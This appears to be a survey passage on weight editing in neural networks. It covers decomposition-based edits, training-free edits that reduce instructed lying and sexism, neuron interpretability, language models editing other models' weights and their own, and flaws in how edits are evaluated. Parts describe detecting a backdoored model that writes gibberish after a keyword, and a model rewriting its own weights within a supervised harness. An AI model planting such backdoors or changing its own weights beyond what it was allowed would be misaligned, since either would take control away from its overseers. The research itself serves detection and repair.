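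Component $c$ reads its input along the direction $v_c$ and writes to the output along $u_c$. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but this decomposition can have more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

Countless sums of this kind give the same matrix, so training looks for one in which only a few components matter for any particular input. A second network predicts which ones, and removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. To enforce this, training repeatedly searches for the most damaging combination, which is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The result is only moderately robust. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations for 320 steps instead of 20, the KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 to 40.2, so components that appear irrelevant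 to an input can still affect the model's output.

The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active components, then edited one by hand. The aim was to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Remapping the colon itself would not work, because colons have many other uses. However, six components in one MLP layer responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The team took one of these, kept its reading direction $v_c$, and replaced its writing direction with a multiple of $u_o$, the direction that makes the token "o" more likely:

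$$W'=W-\left(u_c+\alpha\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)v_c^\top$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and the sign in front of it is negative because $v_c^\top x$ is negative on emoticons. The edit is a rank-one update like ROME's, but its reading direction comes from the decomposition instead of from $C^{-1}k_*$.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters, which learn a low-rank change to the same matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" and leave other predictions alone, then measured how each method traded off the probability of "o" against side effects. An adapter trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off than the manual edit, both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across the whole data set. An adapter trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit on the nearby tokens but not across the data set.

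The adapters benefited from the decomposition because they were trained on examples where the chosen component mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured success only where that component was active, so the result doesn't cover emoticons for which it was inactive. They call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components. The manual edit may be most useful when labelled examples are hard to get, or when someone needs to understand what the edit does.

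### Component edits compared with random ones

Removing a component that seems to have one meaning may still affect much else. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested this in *Weights Read and Write Features*, using one weight matrix from each of three larger models. Their decomposition, ASPD, ties each weight component to a feature of the activations, so that the component is active only when the feature is. ASPD learns by reproducing the matrix's output, whereas VPD relies partly on the model's final output.

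For the test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix. They chose a target feature, found the components that seemed to affect it most, and deleted 1 to 50 of them from the weights. The locality score is the change in the target feature divided by the change in the other features. The table gives this score relative to deleting the same number of random components, so a value below 1 is worse than random. "Several" means the edit targeted a set of features together. The transcoder is a network like the one BLOCK uses to erase concepts. Cao and colleagues reinterpret the transcoder as a decomposition of the weights.

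| Method | GPT-2 small: one feature | Several | Gemma-2-2B: one feature | Several | Qwen-3-8B: one feature | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Transcoder | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

VPD's edits were no more local than random ones, but Cao and colleagues trained this version of VPD themselves, on models far larger than the one it was designed on. Its components in the two largest models were almost impossible to interpret. A language model asked to pick the odd one out of five example passages was right 20–22% of the time, about the same as guessing. The test therefore shows that VPD scaled poorly as they trained it, but doesn't settle whether the emoticon edit was better than a random one.

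ASPD's large ratios also need some care. On Qwen-3-8B with one target feature, the locality scores before dividing by the random baseline were 0.053 for ASPD, 0.050 for the transcoder and 0.020 for VPD. ASPD's lead over the transcoder in the ratios therefore comes almost entirely from its random deletions being less local. A score of 0.053 also means that other features changed about 19 times as much as the target. The experiment measured changes in activations and did not test whether the model's answers changed as intended.

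### Edits from a contrast

Some behaviours, such as lying on request, may involve too many weights for anyone to inspect them individually. An editor can instead find the relevant weights by comparing two conditions. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2023 with *task arithmetic*, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning. If the original weights are $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights are $\theta_1$, the edited model is

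$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative one reduces it. So an editor could fine-tune a copy of the model on an unwanted behaviour and subtract the difference from the original.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, avoid the fine-tuning by comparing activations. In the simplest version, they take 25 general-knowledge questions and ask for a false answer to each in one set of prompts and a true answer in the other. For every input channel $j$ of a weight matrix, meaning one entry of the vector that enters it, they measure the average size of the activation in the two sets, $n_j^F$ and $n_j^T$. The contrast is

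$$c_j=v\,n_j^F-(1-v)\,n_j^T,\qquad v=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

which is positive only if $n_j^F$ is more than $1/r$ times $n_j^T$. With their setting of $r=0.37$, the channel has to be about 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a lie. If $n_j^T$ is 10, for example, an $n_j^F$ of 30 gives a contrast of 0.8 and an $n_j^F$ of 20 gives −1.9.

Each weight then gets the score $|W_{ij}|\,c_j$. The method selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is negative. An $\alpha$ of $-1$ sets these weights to zero, and an $\alpha$ below $-1$ reverses their signs.

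The team tested five models on two collections of prompts that order a model to lie. They counted an answer as honest if it matched the answer the unedited model gave when asked plainly. They compared their method with activation steering, a system prompt demanding honesty, and an older weight edit that selects weights ranking highly for the false-answer prompts but not for the true-answer ones. The table gives the percentage of honest answers.

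| Model | LIARS' BENCH: unedited | Best alternative | New edit | AI Liar: unedited | Best alternative | New edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 27.7 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 82.6 | 90.8 | 47.8 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 84.2 | 90.8 | 73.3 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 81.7 |

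Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report average gains of 6.2 points on LIARS' BENCH and 4.6 on AI Liar over the strongest alternative. The gain was statistically significant on three of the five models and within noise on the other two. The published averages don't quite match the scores for individual models, which give an average lead over each model's best alternative of about five points on LIARS' BENCH and under four on AI Liar.

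A separate edit, built from 25 questions about gender, reduced compliance with instructions to give sexist answers. The edit lowered the average share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. A system prompt with instructions to be fair lowered it to 30.2%, and the edit and prompt together lowered it to 11.9%. The edit raised perplexity by 4–14% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 5.4 points.

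The honesty edit also reduced compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8–29 points on four models, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. It did not change lying that was prompted by an incentive rather than an order. In conversations with several turns, the edited Phi and Falcon models were less honest than the unedited ones. The edit against sexism also made Llama more honest, although the edit's prompts contained nothing about lying. The team concludes that the method partly weakens a shared mechanism for following such orders.

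The new edit and the older one select almost entirely different weights, with an overlap of at most 4%, yet on average both raised honesty well above the level of the unedited models. As with the attention heads in Alpaca, an edit's success is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located in the weights it changes.

### Neurons, features or components

Autoencoders and weight decompositions became popular largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was a mistake. The best-known confusing neuron, in an old image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

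In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but about 70% of a recent sample of 500 from the same model seemed to have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Cammarata's company, found that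 short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they will be active.

For editing, what a neuron adds to the hidden state matters as much as what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its output has a clear meaning, but rewriting its column of $W_{proj}$ to change the Gospel's author would probably also affect the program's name. The Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues found has the same drawback.

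Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Readable neurons therefore don't make it easy to replace one fact by hand. They seem better suited to changing broad behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by their apparent meaning and steered the model with those neurons' output vectors, which worked about as well as trained methods.

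SHIFT's evidence for using features instead of neurons comes from a model with only 70 million weights, and Cammarata finds that larger models have narrower, more recognizable neurons. Repeating SHIFT with neurons in a larger model would show whether it still needs autoencoders. Neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and an editor can delete one exactly by setting its column to zero. A learned component can isolate a direction that no single neuron represents, which matters when the behaviour is spread over many neurons that also have other functions. But the decomposition must be good enough that a component's label predicts the effect of deleting it, and so far the evidence that this is possible comes only from small models and single matrices.

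Interest in complete decompositions may also be declining. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking models down into readable parts. The team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

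## Language models that edit network weights

It takes a person a long time to read a network's neurons, features or weight components and decide which to change. In a November 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT described giving this work to a language model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines the approach as a general-purpose language model reading and writing another network's weights directly, guided by a description in ordinary language instead of gradient descent. When the task is to edit a trained network, the language model usually also has Python and a limited number of trial runs. A hypernetwork also outputs weight changes, but only after training on many practice edits.

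### Networks written from nothing

Takehi's team gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of simple video games and asked it for the weights of a network that could play them. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its network for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into bricks, scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

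Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while one written for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on these versions, so Astra was not recalling a network from its training data. But the comparison with reinforcement learning makes Astra look better than it should, because another group's tuned version of the same learning algorithm reached 679, although its scoring may differ.

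The original Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. When Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate the weights back into Python, both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had in effect compiled a short program into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with unpublished games, where the written networks came close to the writers' own Python programs but did not beat them.

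Recognizing handwritten digits has no such short program, and Astra's networks for that task averaged 49.6% accuracy. Assigning each picture to the digit whose average picture it most resembles gives 82.0%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%.

### Stopping a reasoning loop

In the best-known experiment in the MIT post, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, gives the details. In a first test, 85 of 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could inspect the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a direction that MLP layers 15 and 19 write into the hidden state, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

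Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, write an edit of this kind as

$$W'=W-\alpha\,uu^\top W$$

where $u$ is the unwanted direction, with length one. For any input, the part of the output along $u$ shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$ and the rest stays the same. This is a rank-one update, like ROME's. ROME aims at one subject's key, whereas this edit acts on every input but along a single output direction, which suits a fault that turns up in all sorts of problems.

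| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) reproduced the released edit's result in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, scoring 49.4% on MATH-500. The edit probably didn't teach the model any mathematics, though. Astra could raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi's team concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not create a new ability. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the Qwen gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

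Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 searches with Astra as the editor. Three aimed to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B on mathematics and gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. These edits changed 1,023, about 1.04 million and about 1.98 million weights respectively, all in layer 23. Takehi's edit had changed layers 15 and 19, so an edit's success in one layer is again weak evidence of where the fault lies. The 1,023-weight edit also raised the score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from an edit made for SciBench. This is consistent with an obstacle common to both tasks, such as looping.

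The 9-billion-weight version, which already solved 97.7% of MATH-500, had much less room to improve. Its scores on seven test sets changed by between −1.1 and +3.0 points. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches.

### A robot repair, step by step

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to π0.5, a policy with 3.6 billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In simulation, the policy could turn on a stove when asked in familiar words, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

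Astra could read all the weights, analyse them in Python and save replacements. The rules forbade gradients, training loops and running the policy inside Python. To test an idea, Astra had to send a request to a separate simulator, which ran a batch of episodes or replayed saved inputs. Robot sessions had 40 to 50 requests, and the three sessions on language had 50 each. Zhang and colleagues divided the task variants into practice and held-out sets by a hash of each variant's name, and Astra never saw the held-out variants.

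The language sessions went roughly as follows.

1. *Find a weakness.* In 700 practice episodes the policy succeeded 86% of the time, but in one group of reworded tasks it managed only 14 of 25.
2. *Form a hypothesis.* The robot often carried out the wrong familiar task. Astra singled out words such as "cooker", "basin" and "fermented", whose vectors seemed to lead to the wrong behaviour.
3. *Write an edit.* The policy looks up a vector $E_i$ for each token $i$ of the instruction. Astra moved the vectors of the problem words towards $\bar E_{T_i}$, the vector of a familiar word such as "stove" or an average of several:

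$$E_i'=(1-\alpha_i)E_i+\alpha_i\bar E_{T_i}$$

4. *Check the mechanism.* In one session, Astra replayed "activate the cooktop" with the same image and noise, and measured how far the planned movement was from the one for a familiar wording. The distance was 2.41 before the edit. Changing only the lengths of the vectors left it at 2.42, while changing only their directions cut it to 0.41.
5. *Keep or revert.* Astra tested the edit on practice variants it had set aside, then decided.

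Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues ran each edit on all 765 held-out rewordings.

| Session | Vectors changed | Success before | After | Episodes fixed | Broken | Corrected $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 86.3% | 89.4% | 32 | 8 | 0.0004 |
| B | 20 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 18 | 5 | 0.011 |
| C | 65 | 86.3% | 92.0% | 48 | 4 | $4\times10^{-10}$ |

The significance test counts only episodes whose outcome changed, since an edit with no real effect should break about as many as it fixes. Running three tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest $p$ by three and the next smallest by two. The corrected $p$-values for all three repairs are below 0.05.

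The edits are local by design, because the model looks up exactly the same vectors as before for any instruction that contains no edited token. In session C, all 430 episodes with such instructions kept their outcomes. On the 335 instructions with an edited token, success rose from 74.3% to 87.5%.

Moving the same 65 vectors equally far in random directions lowered overall success slightly, to 85.2%. Replacing each vector outright with that of its familiar counterpart gave 90.5%, not significantly worse than Astra's blend. Most of the benefit therefore came from the list matching each word to a familiar one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare that list with one made by a person, nor did they compare the edit with fine-tuning or rewriting the instruction.

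An earlier test on 200 of the held-out rewordings found gains of only one to four episodes, none significant. The larger test uses one random seed. With one of the other seeds tried on practice tasks, session B's edit caused a net loss of two successes. I would give the most weight to session C.

### What the editor could not repair

Thirteen more sessions dealt with other faults, such as shifted cameras, moved objects and failed grasps. Astra withdrew its edit in twelve of them. The one edit it kept raised success from 48.0% to 48.7%, a difference well within chance.

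One session on failed grasps found that the gripper opens and closes more often in failed episodes because those episodes last longer. These repeated movements occurred in most failures and had looked like the cause. One edit made the gripper reopen three times as often after an empty grasp, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352.

FastWAM, a second robot policy, performed poorly when its instructions still contained scene labels from the benchmark. Astra's first edit suppressed the labels' influence and raised success from 47.7% to 51.3%, but it failed a check on reworded instructions, and three follow-up sessions did not confirm the gain. Deleting the labels from the instructions, without changing the weights, raised success from 48.6% to 70.0% on a separate set of 210 episodes.

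### Planted faults and leftover digits

A benchmark score can't show whether an editor found the fault or compensated for it. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) planted faults in two models that answer questions about pictures, so that every edited weight had a known correct value. The main fault multiplied a quarter of the rows of one matrix by unknown factors. Another fault added noise to some weights of a second matrix, and another reversed the signs of some rows in a third.

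Astra repaired both models almost completely, but it relied on an incidental detail of how the weights were stored. The original weights had 16-bit precision but were stored in a 32-bit file, so the last 16 bits of every undamaged weight were zero. Multiplying a weight in 32-bit arithmetic fills those bits. As a decimal analogy, suppose undamaged weights have two decimal places, such as 0.37 and 0.52, and a fault multiplies them by 1.3. The results, 0.481 and 0.676, have three decimal places, which reveals the damage, and dividing by 1.3 restores the original two. Astra used the extra bits to find the damaged rows and work out their factors. It left the reversed signs unchanged because reversing a sign fills no extra bits.

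Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. The faults remained and the models gave the same answers to every test question, but the trace was gone.

| Damaged weights | SmolVLM-256M: before | After | LFM2-VL-450M: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 38.5% | 83.9% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Rounded | 38.5% | 38.8% | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Rounded, then marked in the last bit | 46.9% | 72.9% | 47.9% | 76.0% |

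The undamaged models scored 83.3% and 75.0% on the questions in the first row. The last row uses other test questions or another copy of the model. The marks in that row were too small to change any answer, but they led Astra to edit the damaged weights again. Marks on healthy weights did not have this effect.

Rescaling a row of rounded weights and rounding again leaves subtle gaps in its values. For example, multiplying the whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9. On SmolVLM, Astra used these gaps once the prompt suggested looking at that kind of statistic, and gained 19.7 points on six new copies, compared with 0.7 for a placebo hint. On LFM2-VL, where the scaling factors were larger, Astra found the rescaled rows by the size of their weights in most sessions without a hint, but it never found the noise. Swapping rows or columns changes only the order of the stored numbers,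 and Astra never found those faults without help.

Ordinary gradient training on the same six copies gained 36.5 points, nearly twice as much as Astra with the hint, so it is the better choice if only accuracy matters. But it changed almost every weight in the matrix and brought the damaged ones no closer to their original values. Aluguvelly recommends that repair studies report the number format of their weights and include a rounded control.

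### A model that edits itself

Fan and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, but it could not use gradients. The software tested each proposed edit on reserved practice problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it.

The model withdrew in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. Accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems was 57.2% before editing and 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% with the three edits, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The best edit added 0.5 to a bias in all 48 linear-attention layers, which, according to the model, makes them forget faster. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose, so this edit, too, seems to have helped by removing an obstacle.

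Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and the check compared each edit with the original model, not with the previous edit. Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but the three results came in rising order by luck and don't show one improvement building on another.

The model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise strong enough to reduce accuracy to zero. The model found a weight in that matrix 1,397 times the median size, while no other output matrix had a weight more than 162 times the median. It capped extreme weights there and in 19 other matrices, which restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the matrix it had correctly identified would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the other 19 caps were unnecessary.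 The damage was unusually easy to spot, because only strong noise had much effect on accuracy.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2B model made no edit, and the 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights and stopped solving problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they analysed only one session per task for each smaller model.

### Finding a poisoned model, and the cost

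Researchers hope to use this approach to inspect a model for hidden faults without running it. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models, one on data that made it write gibberish after a keyword. They gave Astra both sets of weights as text, with no code to analyse them, and asked which model was poisoned.

Astra was right in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison was added in a short extra stage at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The easier case also involved two separately trained models, which differ in many ways. Astra's evidence was that some rare tokens had trained vectors in only one of them. These vectors were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary, and Astra mistook them for the trigger. It never identified the keyword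 or the behaviour.

Astra's ability to read game networks is similarly limited. It named the right game every time when shown four such networks three times each, but a person can get much of the same information from a simple heat map of the first layer. On new games, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed what the actions did.

Goworek and colleagues also question the economics, since running a frontier model to write a small network may cost more than training the network, and a Python program plays the games better than the written weights do. Claims that weight editing improves on established methods for steering, unlearning and model merging need direct comparisons, which are still scarce. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that the networks in the MIT post are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It quotes the Oxford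 researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks the skill probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people.

### Diagnosis or trial and error

An editor with 50 rounds of feedback can raise a score by chance. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that such an edit may come from search rather than understanding. The feedback can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues' best candidate for the 9B model gained 29.7 points on practice mathematics but lost 0.35 on the held-out test.

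A stricter experiment would require the editor, before seeing any results, to identify the cause and predict which inputs the edit will affect. It would also compare the editor with a simple search given the same budget. In Aluguvelly's study, a fixed script that looked for leftover bits gained 40.6 points on SmolVLM, compared with Astra's 45.3, so most of that repair needed no understanding of what the weights do.

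Aluguvelly also tested the editor's programs by freezing them and running them on unseen networks without feedback. A program that Astra wrote from unrounded SmolVLM weights restored at least 98.6% of the rescaled weights in three new copies and left healthy copies unchanged. The regularity it used was real, but it concerned number formats. The program written from rounded weights changed parts of the model that had no faults and lowered the accuracy of healthy copies by 6.9 points.

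An editor that understands a network should also recognize when no edit can work. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) included impossible edits among its 42 tasks. In its tests, frontier agents could read small networks and write working control policies, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

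## How far an edit reaches into what the model says and does

Researchers mostly judge an edit by asking the model a few short questions and comparing its answers with stored ones. But people who use the model may phrase the question quite differently, let the model write until it stops, argue with it, or give it a task that only partly depends on the new fact.

### Teacher forcing

Many published scores rely on *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece while testing whether it can produce that answer. For example, the correct answer to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" is "John Russell Hind", which is three tokens if each word counts as one. If an edit failed, the model might instead answer "Karl Ludwig Harding".

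| Text given to the model | Its most likely next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Karl | John |
| The question and "John" | Russell | Russell |
| The question and "John Russell" | Hind | Hind |

The model gets two words out of three, although without help it would name a different astronomer. For a correct answer $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\left[\arg\max_y P(y\mid x,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1})=y^*_t\right]$$

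In free generation, the model conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of $y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}$, so one wrong token can cause errors in later ones. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, because the score covers exactly $T$ tokens and excludes anything the model would write afterwards.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 zsRE corrections. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% without, so a good part of an edited model's high score may not come from the edit.

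### From published scores to ordinary answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models under more ordinary conditions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, applying six methods to Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, one edit at a time, and scored every edit in two ways.

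The usual test of an edit gives the model the bare question, applies teacher forcing and counts matching tokens. The stricter test puts instructions before the question and lets the model write until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model judges whether the answer is right. Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in the stricter one (38.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat). Harder questions explain little of the drop, because reliability in the stricter test also fell to 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

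To find the cause, the team varied the test conditions on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each column in the table also includes the changes from the columns to its left.

| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | No teacher forcing | Language model as judge | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME (revised version) | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
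| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |

Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered scores more than removing teacher forcing did for every method except GRACE, whose score was already close to zero. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This is not surprising, since ROME's objective raises the probability of the answer's tokens and includes nothing about what follows them. But the unedited model got all these questions wrong, so the comparison can't show how much it would have rambled after a right answer.

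GRACE lost most of its score when the prompt contained instructions. The added text probably moves the activation at the prompt's last token outside the stored key's radius.

### Locality scores and what the model knew

A locality test should compare a model's answers to unrelated questions before and after an edit. The usual zsRE test instead compares the edited model's answer with the one in the data set, which the model may not have given even before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of the unrelated zsRE questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model judged that only about 33% of Llama's answers agreed with those in the data set.

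| | Questions it knew (33%) | Questions it did not know (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stored answer matched exactly | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Tokens matched, with teacher forcing | 40.6% | 37.6% |

Exact matching marks nearly every answer wrong, since it rejects "MIT" when the stored answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token matching is too lenient, because a model that has received "Massachusetts" is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The two scores in the bottom row differ by only three points, so an edit could erase much of what the model knew and lower this measure only slightly.

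CounterFact's neighbourhood score compares only the old answer with the new one, so it misses a shift to some third answer. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output distributions before and after the edit. Their simplest version uses KL divergence, which Mitchell and colleagues had already used for MEND.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new

An edited model may give the new answer to an open-ended question but fail to pick it from a list. Gu and colleagues tested this with three editors, including UltraEdit, which computes its weight changes without first training a hypernetwork. After making their 1,000 corrections, they asked the model each question again, with its original answer and the new one as options. Some versions of the test also offered "uncertain".

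| Editor | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, free generation | New answer chosen from options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues call the mismatch *surface compliance*. It was clear with RLEdit and UltraEdit, whose edits hardly changed what the model chose. AlphaEdit's edits carried over to the new format, but they also did the most damage elsewhere, shifting the log-probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions by 6.3 on average, compared with 4.7 for RLEdit and 2.5 for UltraEdit.

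Even AlphaEdit's edits usually failed when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model then chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model given the same passage (14.0%). Users often want a model to follow a document they supply, but if a company combines editing with retrieval, one outdated news article could override a correction.

### What follows from a new fact

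An edit that makes Andy Burnham the British prime minister should also change the model's answer to "Where was the British prime minister born?" In 2023, Cohen and colleagues named such consequences *ripple effects* and built the RippleEdits collection to measure them. RippleEdits was later used to test PropMEND. MQuAKE, also from 2023, uses *multi-hop* questions, which link the edited fact to others in a chain. Tests of this kind showed early on that a model can recall an edited fact but still fail to use it.

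Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generate such questions automatically. Their software looks up the people and places in an edit in DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and searches those facts for regularities such as

$$\text{spouse}(X,Y)\wedge\text{citizenship}(X,Z)\Rightarrow\text{nationality}(Y,Z)$$

A language model then turns the rules and facts into questions. For example, after an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's nationality to Australian, one question might be about her husband's nationality.

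Fine-tuning GPT-2 large produced the largest gap, with scores of 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap on the edited facts and 0.5 on the related ones. With ROME, GPT-2 medium scored 16.4 on the edited facts and 8.7 on the related ones. These results are weak evidence about how an edit affects related facts, because the edits themselves had mostly failed. Edits to knowledge neurons scored higher on the related questions (14.3) than on the edited facts (1.3), which suggests that many of the questions don't depend on the edit. The rules linking the facts can also be wrong, since spouses often hold different citizenships.

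*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) tests edits on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The edits are realistic changes, such as a new head of a company, but they involve invented people so that the model could not know them already. The paper's method writes a short background story for each change and has the model generate multi-hop questions about it. A copy of the model that can read the story answers these questions, and training teaches the model to give the same answers without the story.

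The table gives accuracy when the model answered without reasoning step by step.

| Method | Reworded edit question | Multi-hop questions | Questions needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% | 13.5% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
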